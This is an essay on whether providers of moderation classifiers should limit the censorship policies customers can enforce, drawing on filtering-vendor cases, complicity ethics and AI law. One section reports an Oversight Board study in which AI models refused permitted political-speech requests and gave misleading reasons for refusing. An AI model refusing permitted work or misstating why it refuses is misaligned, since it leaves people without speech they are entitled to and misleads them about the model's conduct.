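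Sandvine had yet to complete 24 of its 56 promised exits when the restriction ended, so the department gave up much of its leverage before they were done. The digital rights group Access Now raised a similar objection in *Proceed with caution* (2024). It welcomed the reforms but doubted that anyone could yet know whether they would last, and it warned against removing companies from the list too early. The department could presumably list Sandvine again if the company broke its promises.

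Sandvine (2024) described its new rule as selling only in democratic countries. This rule is far easier to check than one about what customers may block, because it requires only a list of countries. But it is also crude. India, for example, is a democracy, yet Dalek and colleagues included it among their ten countries of concern because of its long and disputed history of filtering.

It is unclear whether Egypt has found a replacement. One possible supplier is the Chinese company Geedge, which exports equipment that does much the same job and may be less deterred by an American threat to withhold parts.

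### Apple and the list of forbidden pictures

Apple's case concerns a promise about the future. On 5 August 2021, the company announced that it would search photos people stored in iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse (Parsons, 2021, *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material*). According to Apple's security review, the phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo before uploading it. A perceptual hash is a kind of fingerprint that stays nearly the same if somebody resizes the picture. The phone would then compare this hash with an encrypted list, stored on the phone, of hashes of known abuse images.

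Critics worried less about this list than about what later lists might contain. The software compares fingerprints without analyzing what a picture shows, so whoever controls the list controls what every phone searches for. If somebody adds the hash of a political photograph, the phone will search for that photograph just as reliably. 9to5Mac (2021) gave the example of a repressive government supplying a database that included "Tank Man", the photograph of a man facing a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square, which China censors. Because the list is encrypted, the phone's owner couldn't discover the addition by reading it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that even a narrowly scoped backdoor "is still a backdoor", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Apple defends tech for detecting child abuse images amid privacy concerns*.

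Apple responded within days with an FAQ. MacRumors' *Apple Publishes FAQ to Address Concerns About CSAM Detection and Messages Scanning* (2021) quotes its promise to refuse any government demand to add images other than child abuse material to the detection list. Child-safety organisations would verify the images used to create the list, and Apple's staff would review matches before reporting anyone. The reviewers would certainly notice that Tank Man is not child abuse, but they would work for Apple, so this safeguard would also fail if a government could force the company to cooperate. Apple had refused government demands before, but it also had a commercial reason to comply because it sold phones in the countries that might make them.

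Apple later dropped the plan, so no government tested the promise. The critics' argument also applies to a policy floor. If a provider can make its hosted classifier flag abuse images for every deployer, a government can order the provider to flag something else. The deployers would have no say in the change and might not notice it. A government that deploys the classifier itself writes the policy, so it doesn't need to pressure anyone.

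### Which kinds of leverage survive a download?

| Case | Who set the limit | Leverage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websense in Yemen | The company | Stopping list updates | Updates may have continued; the main provider was using Netsweeper by January 2011 |
| Netsweeper in the Emirates | The company, during a public campaign | Removing a category | Custom blocking remained possible; a Saudi filter was also in use |
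| Sandvine in Egypt | The US government | Export law | The company left or was leaving 56 countries; any replacement in Egypt is unknown |
| Apple's photo scanning | The company | Control of the list | Apple dropped the plan before any government tested its promise |

The provider of a hosted classifier has more control over how customers use its product than Websense had. Closing an account stops the labelling at once, whereas Yemen's filter would have gone on for years blocking the sites already on its list. The provider can also read the customer's policy, so it doesn't have to wait for researchers to report what the customer is blocking. A government that can use export law to threaten the provider's supplies or sales can also make it drop customers, as happened to Sandvine.

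A censor can replace a hosted classifier more quickly than a national filter, which requires buying and installing equipment. Switching classifiers may require only pointing the same software at another model and pasting in the same policy.

Once a censor has downloaded a classifier's weights, the provider loses most of the leverage it had from withholding updates. Filters that use lists of web addresses need constant updates because new sites keep appearing. Netsweeper claimed to categorise 22 million new addresses every day, which few ministries could do themselves. A policy-following classifier has no such list, and the deployer can update its policy without the provider. If the provider withholds the next version, the censor misses an improvement but can keep using the old one.

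A provider that gives its model away also has no leverage from sales. It can't cut off a customer, as Sandvine could by leaving Egypt.

A licence or a trade ban can still make the use illegal, but an older case suggests that this may achieve little. In 2005 the OpenNet Initiative found that Iran's government was filtering the web with SmartFilter, and the government confirmed it. Noman and York quote the reply of Secure Computing, the American company that owned the product. The company said that it had sold no licences to anyone in Iran, where US sanctions prohibited such sales, and that it was taking steps to stop Iranian internet providers from using the software without permission. SmartFilter relied on a list that needed updating, so the company at least had updates it could try to withhold.

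Outside researchers would also find it harder to identify which tool a censor uses. They could identify Websense and Netsweeper because filters leave traces, such as a supplier's name on a block page or a recognisable response from a machine on the network. Even then, Noman and York found that internet providers were increasingly removing such clues. A deleted post looks the same whichever model flagged it. The provider of a hosted classifier may be the only party besides the censor that knows it was used, and if the censor downloaded the classifier, perhaps no one else knows.

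The closest precedent for an open-weight classifier is probably Squid, a free program that stores copies of popular web pages so they load faster. The US National Science Foundation helped pay for it, and anyone may use and modify it. Noman and York found three Syrian internet providers using it to block websites, including those of the opposition. Squid's developers could not cut the providers off by cancelling a subscription, because Squid doesn't require one.

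## Should a provider limit what its customers may forbid?

Unlike Squid's developers, the provider of a hosted classifier can turn a customer away, so it has to decide whether it should. The provider of a downloadable model has to make one decision for all future users before releasing it.

Suppose two deployers write the same policy: "Flag posts in which someone says they have left the faith, defends leaving it or asks how to leave." One is a volunteer-run forum for believers. The other is a ministry that applies the policy to every public post in a country where apostasy (leaving the religion) is a crime. Somebody writes, "I stopped believing last year. How do I tell my parents?" If the forum deletes this, the author can ask on another site. The ministry would delete it from every site, and an official may now know who asked. The forum's rule is harsh but ordinary moderation. The ministry's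 ban fails the three-part test, because the question endangers nobody and a state may not favour believers over non-believers.

### Reasons to set a ceiling

One argument for limiting what customers may forbid is that a provider is partly responsible for harm it could have foreseen and made less likely with reasonable effort. Repressive use of policy-following classifiers is foreseeable, so a provider that does nothing to limit such use is partly responsible for the repression.

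Censorship is a foreseeable use of these classifiers, since developers predict it themselves. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that a model able to enforce arbitrary policies creates "obvious risks". *FlexGuard* (2026), which describes a moderation model with adjustable strictness, warns that people could misuse it for censorship. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, accuse AI safety researchers, themselves included, of unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. They write mainly about controls on what chatbots say, but they also point out that a more accurate classifier makes censorship more effective. They call for outside audits, competition and franker discussion of misuse, but not for limits on customers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* urges providers to keep enforceable red lines for high-risk uses by both states and private organisations.

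The best reply is that this standard of responsibility covers too much. Ball and Hackemann, describing a libertarian view they don't share, note that people can write radical pamphlets in Microsoft Word, yet nobody requires Microsoft to check every document. The comparison fits a downloaded classifier quite well but fits a hosted one badly, because the provider's own servers process the apostate's post and return the classification that the ministry acts on.

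Chakrabarti and colleagues also write that harm from a general-purpose chatbot often comes from individual interactions, whereas a moderation system affects a large population through systematic enforcement. A chatbot that helps one person write an abusive letter does limited harm, while the ministry's one-sentence policy applies to everybody in the country. If providers should take more care when a decision affects more people, then a provider that screens chatbot requests has even more reason to screen a national moderation policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they released their model for download.

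An opponent of such limits can answer that scale also makes a mistaken limit more harmful. If a provider wrongly rejects all rules about leaving a religion, every religious forum on its service loses those rules on the same day. Scale therefore makes the decision more important without showing which choice is right. But the two cases also differ in consent, because the forum's members chose to join, while the country's citizens did not choose to have the ministry sort their posts.

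The other argument for a limit is that a rule to comply with applicable law, such as the one OpenAI attaches to its open-weight classifier, can't restrain the governments that write the law. Those governments are the most dangerous censors, so a provider that wants to prevent serious harm needs a standard independent of local law. In the apostasy example, the ministry complies with the rule automatically. The deployer most likely to break it is a local platform that uses the classifier but leaves the apostate's question up. The UN Guiding Principles support this argument because they ask companies to respect human rights beyond what local law requires.

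Defenders of the legal rule can reply that a law is at least public, while a company's idea of what is repressive may be private and can change without notice. The rule also restrains some deployers, such as an employer in a country with strict privacy law. Ball and Hackemann suggest a standard that doesn't come from a company, under which a use is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, to which virtually all states are formally committed.

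### Reasons to leave the rules to deployers

Many people who build moderation models believe that communities should write their own rules. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), which presents a model for detecting hate speech, says so directly but acknowledges a risk of "aggressive censorship". *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025), on filtering images, prefers user-defined rules to a universal standard. The argument is that people may form groups with stricter rules than the law's, and that these rules mean nothing unless the group can enforce them. A provider's limit that prevents enforcement would then interfere with the group's freedom. For example, a religious forum that had to host arguments for leaving the religion would have less power to set its own rules than a political party or chess club has.

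This argument applies to groups that people can leave. A citizen can't resign from a country's internet, so it doesn't apply to the ministry. It is a strong objection to a ceiling that rejects the apostasy policy no matter who submits it. The argument is harder to apply to cases in between, such as a town where work and marriage depend on the congregation and its forum may be the only place where a doubter could find a sympathetic reader. A provider can't learn this from the policy, so in practice it would have to treat the forum as voluntary.

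Communities may also have less control than the phrase "bring your own policy" suggests. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack", in which a model gives its developer's instructions priority over those of the businesses and communities that use it. A forum may think its rule is firm when it is only one instruction in a hierarchy the forum can't see. Neumann and colleagues also expect communities to reword their rules to suit the model, and volunteers to lose the knowledge that comes from applying rules themselves. A ceiling would add another instruction that the community didn't write, but these problems exist without one. Neumann and colleagues propose disclosure and a right to appeal as remedies, and both are compatible with a ceiling if the provider publishes it.

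A related objection is that foreign companies would be judging other societies' laws. Societies legitimately disagree about the limits of speech, and the leading providers are mostly American or Chinese, so people elsewhere have no say in how they are run. On this view, the providers shouldn't decide which countries' laws deserve enforcement. Chu and colleagues made a similar case for Taiwan. Ball and Hackemann accept that anyone's judgment of a borderline case will reflect their background. The people who correct and test models may also have backgrounds too similar for them to notice this influence. Wisniak told Hendrix that they usually come from Silicon Valley or elite institutions such as Stanford.

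The reply is that a provider does not overrule a law by declining to help enforce it. The ministry's police can still apply the law, just as they could if a foreign printer refused to print their notices. The ministry will probably deny that it is violating anyone's rights, so a provider takes a side by refusing, but it also takes a side if it reads the posts and flags the apostates.

A stronger objection, from critics of concentrated power, is that a limit on what customers may forbid would give anyone who can put pressure on a few companies some control over which rules communities may enforce. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, dominate the market for large models. Ball and Hackemann warn that a government with a large enough market can make such companies follow its rules, as when Google and others censored their products for China. For example, a government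 could demand a limit that stops forums from flagging praise for the ruling party, even on a site run by exiles who fled that party. Texas tried something similar with a law that forbade large platforms to remove posts because of their viewpoint.

Ball and Hackemann's remedy is competition, so that users who dislike one provider's choices can go to another. This would protect the exiles, but the ministry could switch providers just as easily, so competition would weaken good limits on what customers may forbid as well as bad ones.

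A text-based ceiling will also make mistakes, and most of the policies it rejects will come from legitimate moderators, because they greatly outnumber censors. Groups with unusual needs are probably the most at risk. The exiles' ban on praising the government is a viewpoint rule, and so is a ban on religious recruitment in a support group for people who have left a strict sect. Wisniak warned in the same interview that the errors of automated moderation fall disproportionately on marginalised groups, and a ceiling could easily add to that. A rejection would also harm the support group more than a ministry, because the group's volunteers may have to go back to reading every post, while a ministry can pay a contractor for a substitute. A provider can avoid most of these errors by looking at who the deployer is instead of the policy's wording.

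### "Someone else would supply it"

Censors already have many substitutes for these classifiers, so a provider might say that turning censors away would protect nobody. Philosophers have examined this defence closely for arms sales. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls it the inconsequence argument, which holds that supplying an oppressive regime can be permissible if the victims end up no worse off than they would have been otherwise. In 2014 Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States.

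Christensen replies that a seller seldom knows enough to claim that its sales make no difference. It would have to know what other suppliers offer, in what quantity, when and at what price. In 2015, for example, Britain gave a company an open licence to sell crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong. Such licences don't limit the quantity, and the government keeps no record of the value, so it can't plausibly claim that the sales made no difference.

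An open-weight release resembles an open licence, because the provider doesn't know who will use the model or for what. But quantity matters much less for software than for tear gas, since one free substitute can serve every censor in the world. The provider mainly needs to know whether the substitutes are as accurate and easy to use as its own model. They probably are for a ministry in a country with its own AI industry, but may not be for a small office without engineers.

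Christensen's main objection holds even if another seller would supply an exact equivalent. A regime's victims can reasonably take an offer to arm it as a sign that the seller cares little about them, and this insult is itself a harm. One country's sale replaces another's, but each additional offer insults the victims again. The objection applies to a provider that pitches its hosted classifier to the ministry, but it has much less force against a free download, because an offer to the whole world gives apostates little reason to feel slighted in particular.

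Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that unnecessary help can still make the helper complicit. If a burglar breaks into a house with borrowed tools, the lender is an accomplice even though the burglar would have found another way in. The help must contribute something, though, so a provider is not an accomplice if the ministry installs its model but never uses it. Gardner also explains why "if I don't do it, somebody else will" sounds weak when an arms dealer says it. Preventing other people's deals can justify dealing in arms only if that is the dealer's reason for doing it. OpenAI did not release its classifier to keep ministries from using Qwen, so it can't justify the release that way. It can point to the benefits for small forums, but those have to outweigh the harm.

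The defence nevertheless partly reflects how people ordinarily assign blame. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) notes that judgments of responsibility depend partly on what could have happened otherwise. This helps explain why politicians keep using the argument, but it doesn't show that the judgments are correct.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) makes the most careful case for replaceability. MacAskill imagines Sophie, who takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company so that she can donate to charity. Somebody else would otherwise have taken the job and done at least as much damage, so her choice leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people her donations help. MacAskill also defends some jobs that make certain people worse off, if the harm is an unintended side effect and is either smaller than a replacement would have caused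 or outweighed by a much greater good. The paper's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them deliberately inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill does not extend the defence to "reprehensible" work, such as guarding a concentration camp.

MacAskill's argument can apply to a provider that does as much harm as the company it would replace, but only if the provider also does some good that the other company would not have done, as Sophie does by donating. A hosted provider that finds apostates just as accurately for the ministry and keeps the fee does no such good. If it says, "Better us than a company with no scruples," it is claiming to do less harm. That would be true only if it enforced the ministry's policies badly, as Schindler ran the factories, or refused some of them, which is a ceiling. *The Morality of Substitution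 Intervention* examines a similar claim by British politicians, who said that selling weapons to Saudi Arabia made Britain able to limit the harm the Saudis did. A provider that releases a model for download gives up that ability. Its better defence is that repression is an unintended side effect of helping many small communities, and the strength of that defence depends on how large the benefit is.

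The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a way to compare the blame that remains. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, expresses it as a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing and knew the act was wrong. Badness refers to the main wrong, here the punishment of apostates. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential the help was, how close it came to the harm and whether the helper could reverse it. A typical provider doesn't want anyone punished for apostasy, so shared purpose is zero, which makes the second half of the formula zero. The first half is a product, so blame is zero if the provider contributed nothing or could not have known.

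Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula helps separate the cases. A hosted provider that knows its customer is the ministry has a high degree of responsibility, and it contributes to every flag. The provider of a downloaded model knows only that some government might misuse it, and its contribution is further from the harm. If a journalist tells the hosted provider what the ministry is doing and the provider keeps the account open, its responsibility rises. A provider that sent engineers to tune the apostasy policy would be even more responsible. The summary treats consultants who customise a tracking database for an oppressive regime as joint wrongdoers rather than helpers.

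### Can a provider impose only a floor?

A floor protects people who would be harmed if a deployer were too lenient, such as the child in an abuse image, while a ceiling protects people who would be silenced if a deployer were too strict. Someone could support either without the other. A civil libertarian might want only a ceiling, because a floor produces flags that no deployer asked for, and a government could later order the provider to extend the floor, as critics of Apple's photo scanning feared.

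A provider that imposes only a floor, such as a ban on child abuse material, needs a reason to treat that material differently from repression. It can't say that it never overrides its customers' rules, because the floor overrides them. It also can't easily disclaim responsibility for how customers use the model if that responsibility is why it added the floor.

Agreement among countries is a weak reason for a provider to make customers forbid abuse material without limiting what else they may forbid. Nearly every country bans abuse material, while countries disagree about the limits of speech, but nearly every country has also formally accepted freedom of expression, so the difference is only one of degree. A better reason is that abuse material is harmful whoever runs the classifier, whereas the apostasy policy is a private rule when the forum applies it and persecution when the ministry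 does. A provider that releases an open-weight model won't know who runs it, so it can consistently require the ban on abuse material and set no other limits. The same reasoning does not excuse a provider that hosts the classifier and bills the ministry every month, because it knows who its customer is.

### Four positions on the apostasy policy

| Position | Religious forum | Ministry using a hosted model | Ministry using a downloaded model |
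|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Can enforce its ban | Can enforce its ban | Can enforce its ban |
| Floors only | Can enforce its ban | Can enforce its ban | Can enforce its ban |
| Ceilings for state deployers only | Can enforce its ban | Provider refuses | Breaks the licence, but the provider can't stop it |
| Limits on hosted services, open weights left free | Depends on the limit, but can download a model | Provider refuses | Can enforce its ban |

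Setting no limits on what customers may forbid fits ROOST's argument that organisations should apply their own rules. It respects the forum's independence, but it also means that a hosted provider knowingly helps the ministry. A floor (content the classifier must always flag) changes nothing for the apostate, because it only adds to what is flagged.

A ceiling for state deployers separates the two cases correctly. The closest existing rule is Anthropic's ban on identifying content to censor for a government. However, a ceiling that excluded all repressive states would go too far. *Arming the Outlaws* considers the argument that even an oppressive state can have legitimate security needs, and that meeting them can benefit its citizens. For example, the same country's police might want to find death threats against people who have left the religion. A provider could allow that policy and refuse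 the ministry's. It would have to watch for changes to the police policy, though, because one added line could make it flag the apostates themselves.

The state could also hide its involvement by ordering every platform in the country to run the apostasy policy. The deployers would then all be private companies, so the ceiling would have to cover platforms that act under such orders. But the religious forum would receive the order too, and it would have banned the posts anyway. A provider might reasonably keep serving the forum while refusing a general social network, because the network's users didn't join a religious community. A ceiling for states also would not cover private repression, such as an employer searching the staff chat for employees who have left the religion.

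OpenAI now does roughly this, leaving open weights unrestricted while limiting hosted services. The effect on the forum depends on what the hosted limit covers. If the provider rejects every policy against apostasy, the forum loses the service, though it can download a model if one of its volunteers knows how to run it. The ministry can also download a model, and it has more money to run one.

A provider could combine these last two positions, because one concerns who should face a ceiling and the other which models should have one. It could refuse hosted service to the ministry and to general platforms acting on its orders, serve the forum, and release its open-weight model without a ceiling. Apostates would gain little if the ministry then downloaded that model. But the provider would no longer be reading their posts for the ministry, and it would not make the forum justify its beliefs.

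## Who could legitimately set the limits?

A provider that refuses the ministry but serves the forum decides which rules amount to persecution. Whoever writes a floor decides what every deployer must flag. Both decisions affect people who had no say in who makes them, so even a sensible limit raises the question of who had the right to set it.

### Five criteria

Nicolas Suzor, a law professor, argued in *Digital Constitutionalism* (2018) that platforms govern their users and should therefore be judged by the values of the rule of law. On this view, users should have a real chance to consent to the rules. The rules should be public, fairly stable and the same for everyone, and enforcement should follow a fair process. He applied these tests to the terms of service of 14 major platforms, and most did badly.

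The philosopher Seth Lazar adds a demand for publicity in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether those with power over them are using it properly. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane also ask whether an international institution does its job better than the feasible alternatives.

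For limits on a classifier, this work suggests five questions about whoever sets them:

- Have the people affected consented, or do they have representatives?
- Does the body publish its reasons?
- Does it know enough about the model, the language and the local politics?
- Is it independent of the deployer, so that no censor judges its own case?
- Can somebody who loses from a decision appeal?

A ceiling affects a forum's members as well as speakers, because it may force members to put up with posts they wanted moderators to remove.

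### Providers

A provider knows its model better than anyone else does, but by most other measures it is poorly placed to set the limits. Only its customers agree to its terms, not the speakers whose posts the model labels. It earns money from the deployers it would have to judge. It can publish its limits, though this helps only if the model applies them as written.

The best evidence on how evenly models treat political speech is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, a group of 20 experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of the requests about the five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of those about the five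 that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, so the models declined to write things that the person asking could lawfully publish. The models differed widely, which the averages do not show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
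| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

The models' explanations were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and said it couldn't make one about Xi "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer about the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, which don't apply in Australia.

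Nobody knows what caused the gap. The Board lists biases in the training data, later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. The Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) reports that a separate study in *Nature* supports the first explanation. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that it isn't generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on the definition. Fortune (2026) reports that the *Nature* study found Chinese state media in AI training data. The researchers found no evidence that any government had planted text there to influence chatbots.

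The Board's result is also narrower than its headline. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a leader, the models refused 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive places, and they refused nearly all requests for material about violence. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. A model that had only absorbed each country's laws wouldn't do that, so it may have learned instead that some subjects are sensitive. The odds of refusal were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive places after allowing for other differences, but the estimate ranges from 2.8 to 27 because ten places is a small sample.

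A model that won't write political criticism may still classify it accurately, as the tests of Chinese models showed. But a provider that trained a classifier to reject "bans on legitimate political criticism" would be relying on the model's judgment of what is legitimate. If that judgment were as uneven as these refusals, the limit would protect jokes about Trump better than jokes about Xi, and the provider might not know that the model wasn't following its published rule.

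Providers and outsiders can at least test for this. The Board used seven classifiers built on CoPE to sort its 13,524 responses into refusals and answers, and the classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. Meta funds the Board, so the Board isn't disinterested. But Meta's own model had one of the clearer gaps, and the Board commissioned an outside review of the study.

### The dispute over lawful use

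A ceiling forbids something that the deployer's law may allow. When the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the issue was whether a supplier may impose such a limit on a government, although the dispute did not involve censorship. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in late 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

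The government's main argument was about democratic authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". According to the legal analysis site Lawfare, Under Secretary Emil Michael called the company's position "undemocratic" because it added rules to those that Congress had passed. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses makes military planning uncertain.

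Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the limits partly on technical grounds, saying Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company also argued that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law, and that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

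A provider has the most standing when it refuses a customer on technical grounds, because this requires no political authority. It could, for example, turn down a police force because the classifier makes too many mistakes in the local language. But this argument no longer applies once the classifier is accurate enough. A provider that would still refuse to supply a perfectly accurate system for finding apostates is making a moral judgment, and has to defend it on moral grounds.

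In August 2026 the district court ruled for Anthropic, holding that the department could choose any supplier but had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court, applying a different statute, upheld a parallel exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that a company "manipulates" a product, in the statute's sense, when it trains restrictions into it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. They wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

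That reasoning could also cover a ceiling trained into a classifier. The ceiling would still be legal, but the provider could lose its defence business. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that the ruling will discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request in November, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

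The district court's order also shows how little control a provider may have over a government customer. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The two limits existed only in a contract. A provider that installed a classifier on a ministry's own systems would similarly have to trust the ministry to respect any agreed limits.

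Several commentators would take the decision away from both the Pentagon and Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects that the two were bargaining over rules that Congress should set, and Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, also calls on Congress to act. A later Lawfare article calls the present system "regulation by contract", in which procurement deals have to answer questions they were never meant for. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes requiring the executive to obtain congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

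A legislature would represent people much better than a company would. But the argument for letting elected governments decide is weaker for censorship than for weapons. Voters can judge a government only if they can hear criticism of it, so a government that hides criticism damages the consent it relies on. Even a freely elected majority has no right under Article 19 to silence a religious minority. A ministry in a country without free elections can also invoke "all lawful uses", just as the Pentagon can.

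### The deployer's own state

China already sets minimum standards for AI. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers generative AI services offered to the public, especially those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. An appendix lists 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of a service's sampled outputs must contain none of them. Developers must also filter all their training data and may not use any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

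Some of the 31 risks would appear on such a list in any country. SAC/TC 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an earlier draft, combines bias and leaks of personal information with rules on how to answer questions about China's political system. The February 2024 document that formed the basis of the final standard begins its list with incitement to subvert state power and includes damage to the country's image, which could cover a report about a collapsed bridge.

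The standard applies to what a chatbot writes, not to how a forum labels posts, but a government could easily use the same list in moderation classifiers. Ant Group, whose SingGuard forbids "political advocacy" by default, helped draft the standard, as did Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

GB/T 45654-2025 does fairly well on two of the criteria. Anyone can read it, and its drafters know the technology. It also limits overblocking slightly by requiring services to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content. But it fails on independence, since the police belong to the same state that wrote the list. People who want to criticise the government had no representatives among the drafters, and they can't vote the government out. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by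 a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete so hard.

None of this rules out letting a state set the floor elsewhere. A parliament that people can replace may define child abuse material narrowly, and independent courts can correct the definition if it catches too much. A state is much less suited to setting a ceiling on its own censorship. Its courts might do it if they are willing to rule against the government, but a ministry can't be trusted to decide when government censorship has gone too far.

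### The provider's home state

The provider's own government is independent of a foreign ministry and has powers that the provider lacks. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation controls exports of goods with both civilian and military or security uses. Under Article 5, an exporter of an unlisted cyber-surveillance item needs a licence if the authorities warn it that a buyer may intend to use the item for internal repression or serious human-rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a purpose on its own must tell the authorities.

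A moderation classifier would probably fall outside this rule. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people, but developers design classifiers like CoPE to label posts. However, a contractor that built one into a tool for tracking dissidents might need a licence for the finished tool.

American lists can be broader because they target buyers as well as products. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put eight Chinese technology companies on its Entity List over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. One was iFlytek, another drafter of GB/T 45654-2025. The Sandvine case suggests the list can change how a company behaves. But American export rules generally exempt software its maker has made public, so they would do little to stop a listed buyer from downloading an open-weight classifier.

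The usual objection is that export controls follow foreign policy. The Entity List does so by law, since companies are listed for acting against the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States. A repressive ally may therefore receive gentler treatment than a repressive rival, although in 2021 the Commerce Department listed NSO Group, a spyware company from Israel, a close ally. Officials answer to American voters rather than to the people a foreign ministry wants to silence. A listed company can ask the government to reconsider, but the foreign speaker has no part in the process.

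### European platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act instead limits how platforms apply their own rules. Article 14 requires a service to explain its restrictions on users' content in clear language and to describe its moderation tools, including algorithms. The service must enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

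This limits platforms only mildly. A gardening forum may still ban politics, but it has to say so publicly and apply the ban evenly. A platform that published a rule against harassment but gave its classifier a policy against criticising ministers would break Article 14 twice, by concealing a restriction and by disregarding users' rights. The duty falls on the platform, which knows what its policy says, so the classifier's provider doesn't have to guess anyone's motives.

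The Act also does better than any other candidate on appeals. Platforms must give reasons for a removal and say whether they used automation. Except on small platforms, users can complain to the company, which can't use software alone to decide the complaint. They can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding.

A Dutch case shows why this matters for floors. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had broken the Act's rule on explanations when it restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a researcher who had posted criticism of a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse. X's automated systems had apparently linked the post to abuse itself. Mekić learned of the restriction only because others noticed that his account had become hard to find.

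"Due regard" is a loose standard, and courts have had little time to decide what it requires of a private company. The Act also protects only people who use services in Europe, so it does not help people in countries where the state itself writes the policy.

### Human-rights bodies and mixed groups

In a 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then special rapporteur, urged companies to treat human-rights law as the global standard for expression on their platforms, in place of varying national laws or their own interests. No single government controls that standard. He wanted courts, not government agencies, to decide which expression is lawful. He also suggested that the industry set up independent bodies to hold companies to account, much as press councils do for newspapers.

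Human-rights law has the widest formal consent of any available standard, and the UN Human Rights Committee explains its interpretations in public. However, China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has not joined. States also consent on behalf of people they may be oppressing. The larger problem is practical: the Committee can't review millions of moderation decisions or compel a provider to do anything, so someone else has to apply the standard.

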